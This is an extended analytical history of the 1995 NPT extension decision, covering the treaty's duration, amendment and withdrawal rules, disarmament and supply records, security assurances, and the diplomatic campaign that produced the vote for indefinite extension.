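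A weakness in this reasoning is that the treaty has no rule on who may stop the series, when, or by what vote. Italy's amendment had no such rule either, since it left the decision to each government separately. The South African lawyers also noted that the drafters had deleted Italy's automatic renewal, which counts against Bunn's preferred version, in which each period follows the last without a vote. Both he and the South Africans supplied the missing procedure to give one word a purpose. That is a reasonable way to interpret a contract or a treaty, but a weak basis for a vote on whether this treaty survived.

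At the 1995 conference, a group of non-aligned governments led by Indonesia proposed 25-year periods with what Dhanapala and Rydell call a "review and extension conference" at the end of each. Bunn had designed his scheme to avoid this kind of meeting.

### Amendment and withdrawal

A majority's power over the treaty's duration was unusual, because its power over everything else was very limited. Under Article VIII, any member may propose an amendment, but the sponsoring governments must call a conference on it only if a third of the members ask for one, which in 1995 meant 60. The majority that approves the text must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the sponsors circulated the proposal. A majority that includes all the same governments must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the members that have ratified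 it.

Shaker calls this a "double veto". He found no explanation from the drafters for giving members of the IAEA board a veto, and supposed that the reason was the agency's role in inspections and peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina thought the procedure too rigid for such a fast-changing field. The delegate of Dahomey, now Benin, could accept a veto for the nuclear powers in a treaty that mainly concerned them, such as a test ban, but not in one that "in the first instance binds the non-nuclear countries".

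The rule that only ratifying members are bound came from the non-nuclear side. Romania pressed for it in 1967, arguing that a majority could otherwise impose new duties on countries that had never agreed to them. Egypt objected that members would end up with different obligations. Shaker agreed with Egypt, and regretted that the drafters had combined this rule with the double veto. Because of the vetoes, only a widely acceptable amendment could pass, and he saw little reason to let members opt out of it as well. The amendment procedure has been too difficult to use, and Dhanapala and Rydell call it "seemingly impossible".

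None of these vetoes applied to the extension decision. The five nuclear-weapon states had five votes out of 178, and fewer states had to consent to making the treaty permanent than to changing its wording.

A government that disliked the result could still leave by citing "extraordinary events" under Article X, paragraph 1. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compared this clause with the one in the 1963 test-ban treaty that the drafters copied. The older clause already required three months' notice to the other members, and the drafters added notice to the UN Security Council and a statement of reasons.

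Several governments tried to define what would justify withdrawal. Nigeria wanted members to be able to leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if the absence of other states upset the balance of power in their region. Burma proposed failure to carry out the disarmament article in good faith as grounds. Egypt, by contrast, wanted to allow withdrawal only if a member broke the treaty or a state outside it was supplying nuclear weapons to others. The superpowers preferred to leave the grounds undefined. Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the break-up of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds, and American officials also stressed violations by other members.

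Nielsen and Simpson read the clause as letting the Security Council examine the departing state's reasons and express a view, but not veto the withdrawal. The Soviet Union had thought the clause unnecessary because sovereign states could always leave a treaty, and had worried that writing the right down might seem to limit it. Bunn and the lawyer John Rhinelander argue in an article on withdrawal, published by the Acronym Institute, that the clause does limit the right. In their view, when a treaty among many states has such a clause, a member may leave only if it meets the clause's terms, because every other member has an interest in the promise.

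According to Shaker, Rusk told the Senate in 1968 that a general war between nuclear powers would end or suspend the treaty. A local war would not, he said, and a country involved in one would still have to use the withdrawal clause to leave.

### Ninety votes in 2020

The choices made in 1995 would have had their main effects 25 years later. The table assumes 25-year periods and the same 178 members in 2020, so a majority is still 90 votes. By then the treaty had about 190 members, which would have raised the majority to 96.

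| Choice in 1995 | In 2020 | Who must find 90 votes | If nobody finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues, with no vote | Nobody, since a majority has no power to end it | The treaty continues, which suits the nuclear-weapon states and every member that relies on its neighbours' promises |
| One period of 25 years | The treaty ends | Nobody, unless the members accept a second extension conference | The treaty ends, which suits a government that wants to be free to build weapons |
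| Rolling, unless a majority stops it | A new period to 2045 begins | Members that want to end the treaty | The treaty continues, which suits its supporters |
| Rolling, only if a majority approves | The members vote on a new period | Members that want to keep the treaty | The treaty ends, which suits its opponents |

The two kinds of rolling extension would treat an even split differently. If 89 members wanted to continue in 2020 and 89 wanted to stop, the treaty would run on to 2045 under the negative mechanism and end under the positive one. Absences could also end the treaty under the positive mechanism. If 100 members wanted to keep it but 15 of them did not attend, the remaining 85 would be too few to extend it, even though most members supported it. Under the negative mechanism, the treaty would continue despite those absences.

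The positive mechanism therefore offered non-nuclear governments the most bargaining power. Any 89 of them could have withheld their votes until the nuclear-weapon states made concessions, and the Acronym Institute counted more than 100 Non-Aligned Movement members among the parties in 1995. Bunn's figure of 65 came from a 1992 count. But to carry out the threat, the 89 would have had to give up a treaty that also protected them from each other. According to the institute, many non-nuclear states both wanted this leverage and feared it.

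Bunn recommended the negative mechanism because it could make the treaty last indefinitely and still preserve the bargaining power of the non-nuclear states, but it is hard to achieve much of both. Ending the treaty would have required 90 governments to prefer no treaty at all, and to attend and vote that way, so a nuclear-weapon state would have had little to fear in 2020 unless relations had already become very bad. The mechanism would still have given members a fixed date for judging progress on disarmament.

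A single 25-year extension looks like the strongest threat, since the treaty would have ended in 2020 without anyone voting against it. The members could have negotiated a replacement before then, but each government would have been free to refuse to join or to demand concessions for joining. The disarmament article, which contains the only general treaty obligation on the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate away their arsenals, would also have lapsed.

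The dispute over the default outcome affected bargaining in 1995. If Graham was right, supporters of a permanent treaty could accept a deadlock, because the treaty would continue without a decision. If India and Nigeria were right, those supporters needed 90 votes before the conference ended. No court had ruled on the question, so a government that wanted to keep the treaty could not safely let the conference fail.

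## What the non-nuclear-weapon states received from 1970 to 1995

When the treaty's members met in New York in April 1995, they had to review its first 25 years and decide how long it would last. The Acronym Institute reports broad agreement that the non-nuclear-weapon states had kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, with Iraq as a proven exception and North Korea as a probable one. Governments agreed much less about what those states had received in return.

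### Warheads, treaties and tests

In 1970 the five nuclear-weapon states had about 38,000 warheads, of which the United States held 26,000 and the Soviet Union nearly 12,000. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967, but the Soviet one more than tripled between 1970 and 1985. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world total peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000. By then the treaty, which called for an end to the arms race "at an early date", had been in force for 16 years.

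How much of that growth governments had reversed by 1995 depends on whether one counts retired warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the website Atomic Archive, gives 10,904 American and 18,179 Russian warheads for that year. With the three smaller arsenals, the total is about 30,000, a fifth less than in 1970. But both countries also had retired warheads that they had not yet dismantled. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates 3,635 of these in the United States and 11,385 in Russia, which brings the total to more than 40,000.

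Several delegations, and the Non-Aligned Movement as a whole, said in 1995 that stockpiles were larger than in 1970. That is true only if the 1995 figure includes retired warheads, which the 1970 estimate leaves out. Counted the same way in both years, the five states' combined stockpile had fallen modestly, with all of the reduction coming after 1986. France and China had increased their stockpiles, France from about 36 warheads to 500 and China from 75 to 234. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world total had since fallen to 12,187 by January 2026.

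Washington and Moscow were negotiating about nuclear arms for much of this time, and signed eight agreements.

| Signed | Agreement | What it restricted | Status in April 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | SALT I | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Lapsed in 1977 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against missiles | In force |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Size of underground weapon tests | In force since 1990 |
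| 1976 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Size of underground explosions for civil purposes | In force since 1990 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Numbers of long-range missiles and bombers | Never in force |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of shorter and intermediate range, all of which it banned | In force since 1988 |
| 1991 | START I | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads on them | In force since December 1994 |
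| 1993 | START II | The same weapons, at lower levels | Not in force |

The agreements of the 1970s capped missiles and bombers, but the arsenals went on growing because each side could still put more warheads on each missile, according to CSSS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019). Kristensen and Norris add that even the later agreements did not require anyone to destroy a warhead. Much of the reduction came after 1991, when the United States and Russia retired large numbers of warheads on their own initiative. The non-nuclear-weapon states had no part in the talks on any of these agreements.

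The non-nuclear-weapon states most wanted a comprehensive test ban, a treaty against all nuclear explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble refers to an earlier promise to keep negotiating for one, and non-aligned governments treated it as the main test of whether the nuclear-weapon states were keeping their word. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a ban from 1978 to 1980 but reached no agreement. Full negotiations began only in January 1994, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. From 1970 to 1994 the five nuclear-weapon states carried out about 1,030 tests, half of all the nuclear tests in history and an average of one every nine days.

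By early 1995 only China was still testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Britain, which tested at the American site in Nevada, had stopped too, and France had paused. The negotiators in Geneva had not finished the test-ban treaty, but on 6 April Britain dropped its demand for a right to test "in exceptional circumstances".

At the conference that month, the United States reported that it was dismantling up to 2,000 warheads a year. Russia said that the arms race "had ceased and been reversed". Britain said that by the end of the decade it would have 21 per cent fewer warheads than in the 1970s, and that it would join disarmament talks once the American and Russian arsenals were down to hundreds. The chairman of the committee on disarmament, Isaac Ayewah of Nigeria, asked several times whether the arms race had ended or only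 abated. Venezuela replied that "at an early date" could not possibly mean 25 years later. Austria, Ireland and Sweden refused to join a European Union statement that the race was over.

### What the disarmament article requires

Whether this record breached the treaty depends on what Article VI requires. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, from an obligation of result, such as a builder's duty to deliver the house. Under the article, members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which sounds like an obligation of conduct.

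The International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI as a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations" on nuclear disarmament. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen agreed that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. They included a judge from each of the five nuclear-weapon states, though judges sit as individuals and do not represent their governments. The court set no deadline and did not find that any state had failed in this duty. Its opinion came in July 1996, 14 months after governments made the treaty permanent.

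Christopher Ford, then an American official who dealt with the treaty, attacked the court's reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), partly on procedural grounds. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and nobody had asked the court what Article VI meant. He therefore considered the passage a dictum, a judge's remark on a matter the case did not raise, and thought the court might even have exceeded its authority by making it.

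Ford argued mainly from the treaty's text. The drafters wrote flat prohibitions in Articles I and II, so they knew how to impose a firm duty, but in Article VI they wrote only "pursue". The preamble refers to eliminating nuclear weapons under a treaty on general and complete disarmament, meaning the disarmament of all armed forces, and to easing international tension to make this possible. Ford concluded that the drafters did not expect the nuclear-weapon states to disarm completely before these conditions were met.

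The negotiating record supports him. India and Egypt wanted the treaty to require cuts in existing stocks, but even the other non-aligned states on the Geneva committee did not back them. Mexico then proposed that members "pursue negotiations in good faith" on a list of specific measures. The superpowers kept that phrase but dropped the list. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, later said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

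Ford also thought the court's reading was illogical. A negotiation needs at least two parties, so a state that bargained honestly with a partner who refused every offer would be in breach through no fault of its own. He argued that, since Article VI applies to every member, the many non-nuclear governments that had done nothing towards general disarmament would also be in breach under a strict reading.

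Ford has the better case on the wording. The court's best support is the principle of good faith, since a government that negotiates for decades without intending to finish is not negotiating honestly. But Ford's reading covers that situation too, because he accepts that a state that makes no good-faith effort is in breach. In practice, a failure to finish could be enough to prove a breach under the court's reading, while Ford's would require evidence that the government was not serious.

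The refusal to negotiate a test ban is hard to defend even by Ford's test. In 1990 the Soviet Union was ready to start talks at once, but the United States and Britain refused, calling a ban a long-term objective. They cannot be excused as honest negotiators who failed, because they refused to begin. Ford would answer that a state can show good faith in other ways, including unilateral cuts, and by that generous standard the United States could point to the INF Treaty and its talks on long-range weapons.

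In *"Disarmament" Under the NPT*, Kiernan (2012) sought a middle position, in which partial reductions count as compliance and members discuss further measures more or less continuously. He also cites a White House memorandum of January 1969 that called Article VI "an essentially hortatory statement", so officials in Washington expected little from the article before it took effect. Some critics, on the other hand, overstated the obligation. According to Bunn, the Non-Aligned Movement's foreign ministers complained in 1993 that the nuclear-weapon states had not met their commitment to disarm "within a time-bound framework", but Article VI contains no such framework.

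### Nuclear energy and the suppliers

Article IV obliges members to help one another with nuclear energy but sets no amount, so nobody could show that a donor had given too little. Help came through reactor sales and the IAEA's technical assistance. Developing countries asked for more at all four Review Conferences before 1995, according to the Acronym Institute's *The NPT and Early RevCons* (2000). In 1975 the members agreed that suppliers should give weight to treaty membership when choosing whom to assist. In 1985 the members asked for a fund to help developing countries pay for nuclear energy. The IAEA created a committee on guaranteed supplies in 1980, but by 1990 it had been idle for some years.

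Membership brought little commercial advantage. Suppliers disagreed about which safeguards Article III required on exports to countries outside the treaty. Canada and the United States wanted inspections to cover all nuclear activities in the buyer's country, but other suppliers thought it enough to inspect the goods they had sold. Until 1992, therefore, a country that had refused to join could buy a reactor and keep the rest of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors, while a member had to open its whole programme.

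India's 1974 nuclear test made suppliers more careful. The material for the explosion had come from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Later that year the main exporting countries began meeting in London, privately at France's insistence, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Another group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, was already listing the items that exporters should sell only under safeguards. The London group went further. In guidelines published in 1978, it asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" with technology that could produce bomb material, and its members tacitly agreed to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

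France stopped helping Pakistan and South Korea build reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and West Germany held back on supplying similar technology to Brazil. Pakistan and Brazil were not in the treaty, but South Korea had joined in 1975. West Germany, Japan and Italy had understood Article IV to allow members to run such plants under inspection. In 1978 the US Congress required the government to renegotiate its existing nuclear agreements on stricter terms, which angered allies as well as developing countries.

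Non-aligned governments protested at the 1980 Review Conference. They wanted suppliers to honour their contracts with members and to stop threatening to cut off supplies unless members accepted tougher terms. The suppliers replied that they had promised not to help anyone build a bomb. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been secretly trying to make bomb material, partly with help from engineering firms in Germany and elsewhere that had no previous connection with the nuclear industry. In 1992 the suppliers added rules for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and finally made inspection of a country's whole nuclear programme a condition of sales to states outside the treaty. Iraq's cheating justified the suppliers' caution, but their restrictions also applied to members that had not cheated.

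Demand for reactors was also falling. The rush of orders that followed the 1973 oil crisis was over by 1980, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 made nuclear power less attractive.

Non-nuclear members never received the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions that Article V had promised. The Soviet Union set off 124 such explosions at home by its official count, so the technology existed. But after India called its 1974 test peaceful, few governments wanted to spread the practice. The test ban that non-nuclear states were demanding would also have outlawed peaceful explosions.

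### Promises about nuclear attack

The treaty does not include two promises that a state giving up nuclear weapons may want from the states that keep them: to help it if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons (a positive assurance), and not to attack it with their own (a negative assurance).

In June 1968 the treaty's three sponsors gave only a positive security assurance, which the Security Council welcomed in Resolution 255. They promised to seek immediate action by the Council, which some governments thought added nothing to the UN Charter. Any permanent member could also veto that action, even if that member was the attacker.

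In 1978 the five nuclear powers each made a negative promise, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. China's had no conditions. France's covered only states in nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose governments have agreed to ban the weapons, though France widened it in 1982. The Soviet Union's covered states that had renounced the weapons and had none on their territory. Britain and the United States made an exception for non-nuclear states allied with a nuclear power. Egypt and Nigeria led the demand for something stronger, and non-aligned governments wanted all five powers to make a single, legally binding promise to every non-nuclear member, without exceptions. In 1990 Nigeria submitted a draft of such an agreement, which could have become a protocol to the treaty.

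Resolution 984, of 11 April 1995, gave them part of this. It contained both kinds of assurance, and all five nuclear-weapon states took part. China kept its unconditional promise. The other four, in nearly identical wording, promised not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member unless it joined a nuclear-weapon state in attacking them or their allies. But these were still national statements, and governments disagreed about whether a Council resolution made them binding. According to CSSS, the Western powers refused an unconditional promise because they wanted to keep a possible enemy uncertain and might face a non-nuclear state with chemical or biological weapons.

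A government could join a regional nuclear-free zone to get a binding and unconditional promise that nuclear weapons would not be used against it. By the end of 1979 all five nuclear-weapon states had made this promise to Latin America by signing a protocol to the region's treaty. The South Pacific negotiated a similar treaty in 1985, partly because France was testing weapons there, but France, Britain and the United States had not signed its protocols by the time of the 1995 conference.

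### Rivals who had made the same promise

Bunn stressed that members benefited because their rivals had renounced the bomb too. This benefit mattered most to the large majority of members that had no alliance with a nuclear power. It came from the promises of other non-nuclear-weapon states, so the nuclear-weapon states gave up nothing to provide it.

The benefit grew quickly just before the extension vote. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and Argentina in 1995, and Brazil committed in 1994 to bringing the Latin American treaty fully into force. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, agreed to give them up and join as non-nuclear states. By 1995 India, Israel and Pakistan were the only states with nuclear capabilities that had made no binding promise on non-proliferation.

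The benefit was also uneven. Arab members had renounced the bomb while Israel had not, and South Africa's neighbours were in the same position until South Africa joined the treaty in 1991. The assurance also depended on the inspections. Under the system the IAEA adopted in 1971, inspectors checked the material and plants that a state had declared and did not search for hidden ones. Most of their effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and, by the 1980s, little apparent interest in weapons. In 1991 Iraq's neighbours learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme under this system.

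### What the Review Conferences could not enforce

The Review Conferences were supposed to remedy slow disarmament. Ford notes that in 1965 the United States suggested periodic reviews as an alternative to writing specific disarmament steps into the treaty. Several delegations that opposed such steps said that dissatisfied members could raise the matter at the reviews.

Members called for disarmament from the beginning. In 1975 they agreed on a declaration that expressed serious concern about the continuing arms race and urged negotiations on a test ban. In 1980 non-aligned governments called for a working group to negotiate an end to weapons production and a phased reduction of stockpiles. The nuclear-weapon states would not accept their disarmament demands, and the conference ended without a declaration.

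Shaker, the historian of the negotiations, presided over the 1985 review conference. He was determined to avoid a second failure, so he set out the disagreement over the test ban in the declaration. In one passage non-nuclear states called for the ban, while Britain and the United States gave priority to deep cuts in arsenals and the Soviet Union said it was ready to negotiate a ban at once. The declaration also recorded that the objectives of Article VI had not been met. This method failed in 1990, because Mexico and others would not accept a declaration that omitted a call for a test ban, and the nuclear-weapon states would not agree to include one.

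The custom of consensus let the nuclear-weapon states block any criticism they would not accept, and there was no penalty for ignoring a declaration that passed. The 1985 declaration urged a halt to nuclear testing until a ban was ready, but nuclear-weapon states carried out 174 tests between 1985 and 1989. It also called on suppliers to require countries outside the treaty to accept full inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted this requirement seven years later, after the discoveries in Iraq.

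The reviews were also selective about which non-nuclear states they discussed. Arab and African members supported each other in raising Israel and South Africa, but the non-aligned group had little wish to discuss India, Pakistan, Argentina or Brazil. The collapse of the 1990 conference also put useful work at risk. Members had agreed to urge the IAEA to make special inspections where it suspected cheating, and a few governments had to ask the agency to circulate that text so that it would not be lost.

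The extension vote gave the non-nuclear-weapon states a stronger position than any review had, because the treaty could not be made permanent without their votes. The end of the Cold War explains much of the progress after 1990, including the start of test-ban negotiations. Britain gave up its testing exception on 6 April and the Security Council adopted its new assurances on 11 April, probably because of the approaching vote at the conference, which opened on 17 April.

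## How a majority for indefinite extension was assembled

The non-nuclear-weapon states held 173 of the treaty's 178 votes in April 1995, and for years well-informed people had doubted that enough of them would vote to make it permanent. Onderco (2019), in *The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the NPT Extension*, quotes a mid-1980s memo in which John Simpson, a lecturer at the University of Southampton who worked on nuclear policy, called the treaty "very fragile". Simpson thought its members would probably extend it for five years. A few months before the conference, Mallin (1995) still considered three outcomes plausible: permanence, a series of fixed periods, or a recess until governments had achieved particular objectives. Yet on 5 May 1995 Canada submitted a one-sentence proposal for indefinite extension with 103 sponsors, 13 more than the majority the treaty required.

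### The American campaign

American officials worried first about attendance, because absences counted against every option and only 84 of about 140 members had come to the 1990 Review Conference. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the US arms control agency responded by proposing to hold the 1995 conference in New York, where many small states had diplomats, instead of Geneva. Officials believed that they could win over most of the absentees, and that governments inclined to resist would find it harder to do so in person. The other members agreed to the move in May 1993.

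The United States also encouraged new members to join. Several very small Pacific states joined in time to vote, and the US Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau. This helped because two new members who supported indefinite extension added two votes but raised the required majority by only one.

Thomas Graham, the government lawyer who had argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue even without a decision, became the president's special representative for the extension in 1993. He spent about a year and a half visiting capitals to argue for permanence. On 1 March 1995 President Clinton said in a speech that nothing was more important for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than making the treaty permanent. *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995) reports interviews with delegates in New York as the conference ended.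 Miguel Marín Bosch, Mexico's chief negotiator on nuclear questions, told Welsh that Clinton's personal commitment had changed the campaign. He said that Graham's "calm campaign" became a "crusade" once officials throughout the American government had their orders, and that some ambassadors pushed much harder than others.

America's allies joined in, particularly after a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 1994 went badly for the West. Iran asked how the conference would vote if governments submitted several proposals, and in what order it would take them. The questions were reasonable, but Western governments had avoided them because answering would have acknowledged that there were several valid options. Much of the Non-Aligned Movement backed Iran. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, call the meeting "a strategic calamity" for the West. Tariq Rauf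 had served in the Canadian delegation, and Rebecca Johnson followed the conference as an independent analyst.

The Western governments responded with démarches, the formal approaches that embassies make to foreign ministries. According to Onderco and Nuti, the European Union had already decided to urge countries to join the treaty and attend its meetings, and it now stepped up that effort. The Acronym Institute reports that Cairo and Pretoria received démarches almost weekly, and suggests that the September setback may have helped the Western governments by forcing them to organise.

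### Teaching diplomats the treaty

Many of the diplomats who would make the decision knew little about the treaty. Ben Sanders, a Dutch official who had worked in the secretariats of the 1980 and 1985 Review Conferences, noticed that most delegates were generalists posted to Geneva who moved on to other subjects after a few years. In 1986 he and Simpson founded the Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation to teach them. American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and several Rockefeller funds, paid for nearly all of it.

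The programme published a newsletter, which by 1995 reached 2,797 recipients in 117 countries, and ran seminars on four continents. A core group of diplomats and academics met twice a year and supplied the lecturers. Its members disagreed about extension. Onderco lists Mohamed Shaker of Egypt, Roland Timerbaev of Russia and Jayantha Dhanapala, the future president of the conference, among those opposed to making the treaty permanent. But the organisers left Marín Bosch out of a major meeting because they thought he preferred political fights to discussing the substance.

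In October 1994 the programme held a seminar for senior diplomats on the Rockefeller estate outside New York. *Issues at the 1995 NPT Conference* (1994), Simpson's report on the seminar for PPNN, describes nearly universal agreement that the treaty should continue. Simpson shared the fear that a short extension, chosen in the last days of bargaining, could end the treaty by accident. He also noted the legal doubts about extending it for a series of periods, and warned that some versions might have needed the approval of the US Senate.

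Simpson described real problems and did not recommend an option. But a diplomat from a small ministry could easily have concluded that rolling extension was the risky choice, and Western governments were telling the same diplomats that it was. Onderco found no indisputable evidence that the programme changed the course of events. Former heads of the American, Russian, British and Dutch delegations remembered it as a place for training and meeting people, where nobody negotiated. It did let Dhanapala get to know other delegates and their views before he presided over the conference.

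### Canada collects signatures

After the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, Canada set out to build the majority. As a country without nuclear weapons, it could argue that a permanent treaty was good for countries like itself. Officials listed 74 governments to approach in March and April, of which 27 leaned towards indefinite extension, 28 were undecided and 19 leaned against. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador for disarmament, worked on nothing else for six months. Canada's ambassador to the UN gave lunches for delegates, and its embassy staff repeatedly visited foreign ministries. Westdal told Welsh that the Canadians had identified the leading critics in the Non-Aligned Movement and the members that might be persuaded, then tried to "undermine and isolate the critics".

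The Office of Scientific and Weapons Research's *The NPT Extension Conference* (1995), a secret American intelligence assessment dated 10 April, put support for indefinite extension at 92 governments, about 30 more than in January. That was two more than the required majority, but the analysts did not consider this majority secure. Most of the 92 were European states, Russia and other former Soviet republics, whose support was firm. The rest included the six Central American states, half of the Caribbean ones and about a dozen French-speaking African countries inclined to follow France. Some of these governments had said they would not oppose a common non-aligned position if one emerged. Others might stay away, abstain or settle for a second choice.

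This uncertainty made a public commitment valuable. On 21 March the Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, suggested to the Western governments that they find a way to show their support. Britain supplied a one-sentence text on 6 April, and Canada opened a list of sponsors on 19 April, two days after the conference began. The deadline for proposals was 6 p.m. on 5 May.

Meanwhile 116 governments spoke in the general debate. By Rauf and Johnson's count, about 80 backed indefinite extension in some form, 10 opposed it (seven of them Arab states) and 7 supported other proposals. The other 19 or so did not commit themselves. Eighty was short of a majority, but about 60 members had not spoken. Dhanapala consulted many of them privately and concluded that a majority existed, though many in it wanted indefinite extension "plus a lot more", especially on nuclear disarmament.

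| Date in 1995 | What was counted | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| January | Public supporters, by Westdal's count | 16 |
| January | Public and private supporters, by American intelligence | About 60 |
| Late March | Public and private supporters, by American intelligence | 92 |
| April | Speakers in favour in the general debate | About 80 of 116 |
| 28 April | Sponsors of the Canadian text | 60 |
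| 1 May | Sponsors | 65 |
| 4 May | Sponsors | 90 |
| 5 May | Sponsors when Canada submitted the text | 103 |

The signatures came in much more slowly than the private assurances, partly because some supporters held back on purpose. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland and other governments feared that an early majority would end the talks in Dhanapala's office about what the nuclear-weapon states would promise in return. Some Arab states favoured permanence but, out of respect for Egypt, would not sign, and some African states waited out of respect for South Africa.

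### South Africa's choice

South Africa had more influence over undecided governments than its single vote would suggest. It had dismantled its own bombs, Nelson Mandela had become president in 1994, and it had just joined the Non-Aligned Movement. Early in 1995 it looked as if it might support rolling extension. In January it gave the other members a legal analysis of the options that treated extension by successive periods as lawful, and on 10 March it suggested such an extension as a compromise. But when the conference opened, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported indefinite extension and proposed an accompanying statement of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament.

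Peter Goosen, one of the South African negotiators, told Welsh how the government had reached this position. Officials examined who supported each option and what it would mean for the treaty, and concluded that the treaty protected South Africa better than nuclear weapons had. The number of states close to having a bomb had fallen, and only two members had broken the rules in 25 years. The government also wanted to press the nuclear-weapon states, but it rejected any extension that would end if they failed to meet a condition, because the non-nuclear states would then lose the treaty too. Amending the text was too difficult. That left political commitments, which members could use to judge the nuclear-weapon states at later conferences without putting the treaty at risk.

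The American intelligence analysts, however, thought that South Africa had favoured permanence all along and had floated the rolling option to win over its southern African neighbours, an important pocket of opposition. If they were right, the change in South Africa's position was mainly tactical. Goosen's account is consistent with either version.

American pressure may also have played a part. South Africa needed foreign investment and was building closer economic ties with the United States. Craig and colleagues quote a member of its delegation who asked how a government could avoid seeming to have "caved in" when its own interests led it to the position Washington wanted. Still, the reasons Goosen gave were specific to a country that had built the bomb and given it up, and they would have applied without American pressure. South Africa also declined to sponsor the Canadian text so that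 it could present its principles as an impartial party.

### An opposition with five different aims

The governments that opposed indefinite extension agreed on little else. The Acronym Institute observed that Western states were united on extension but divided on disarmament, while nearly the reverse was true of the non-aligned states.

| Government | Preferred extension | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
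| Nigeria | One short fixed period | Disarmament and binding security assurances |
| Venezuela | A 25-year period with a further decision at its end | A compromise between permanence and a short extension |
| Indonesia | Rolling periods, of a length it had not settled | Keeping pressure on the nuclear-weapon states |
| Iran | Rolling periods | Access to nuclear technology |
| Egypt | None until Israel joined the treaty | Israel's nuclear programme |

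Each of them had a grievance that the others shared only in part. Iran wanted to complete two power reactors at Bushehr that German firms had abandoned, and blamed American pressure for the delay. It presented this as part of a general complaint that exporters denied technology to developing countries. But speakers from supplier states had told the October seminar that in one year officials refused only 300 of 20,000 applications for export licences. Four of those refusals were for nuclear items, all bound for countries outside the treaty. Egypt cared about Israel above all, and the Arab states it led took little part in other debates. Only about 60 countries had any nuclear facilities, and for many other non-aligned governments the question had little practical importance. The Acronym Institute says that some of them were happy to trade their support for aid or commercial favours.

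Adolfo Taylhardat, who led the Venezuelan delegation, had seen early that governments were splitting between permanent extension and a short or conditional one, and had designed his 25-year proposal to attract both sides. Indonesia, Iran and others liked the general idea but could not agree on the length of the periods. They settled on 25 years only when non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the conference's second week.

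Even then the ministers did not adopt the proposal. South Africa defended indefinite extension at Bandung against heavy criticism, and its refusal to give way prevented a common position. Taylhardat blamed governments under outside pressure for blocking the agreement, and said the non-aligned had "died at Bandung". Both explanations may be true, since at least a dozen other non-aligned members had already promised support to the West. Without a common position, more than half of the treaty's members no longer had a bloc to wait for. A few more governments signed Canada's list on 1 and 2 May, and 10 to 13 signed on each of the next three days.

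Venezuela gave up its own proposal after Bandung. Near the end of the conference it agreed to sponsor Canada's, and Taylhardat resigned as head of the delegation. He had been willing to stop opposing permanence but saw no need for Venezuela to support it in public, and told Welsh that it was "a question of dignity".

### The ballot that nobody could agree on

Iran's questions about voting were still unanswered when the delegations arrived in New York. Western and Eastern European governments wanted a public roll-call vote. Most non-aligned governments wanted a secret ballot because, they said, the United States, France, Australia and others had been strong-arming them. Delegates tried several compromises at a special meeting on 14 and 15 April, such as publishing only the final vote if there were several rounds. Some non-aligned delegates then proposed a vote on whether the ballot should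 be secret, and the Northern governments refused. According to the Acronym Institute, they were not sure they would win it.

Vice President Al Gore told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine its "democratic spirit". Russia wanted to block the adoption of any rules until the delegates had settled the ballot rule. This would have kept the conference from starting, and Russia's Western partners persuaded it not to. The members adopted the other rules provisionally and asked Dhanapala to find a solution by 26 April. He told journalists that day that both sides were "very strongly entrenched". On 10 May the delegates finally adopted a rule for a written ballot, although they knew by then that they would not hold one.

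An open vote was defensible, since governments normally vote openly at the UN and their citizens may want to know how they voted. But the intelligence analysts had given Washington a more practical reason, which was that a public ballot would help keep the support of wavering governments. Nugroho Wisnumurti, Indonesia's ambassador to the UN, was on the opposing side and came to the same conclusion. He told Welsh that the sponsors feared losing part of their majority if the vote were secret.

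The deadlock over how to vote helped the supporters of indefinite extension, because it left Canada's list as the only measure of opinion that everyone could see. Governments could join the list only by signing it, so supporters in effect got an open ballot on their proposal instead of the secret ballot their opponents wanted.

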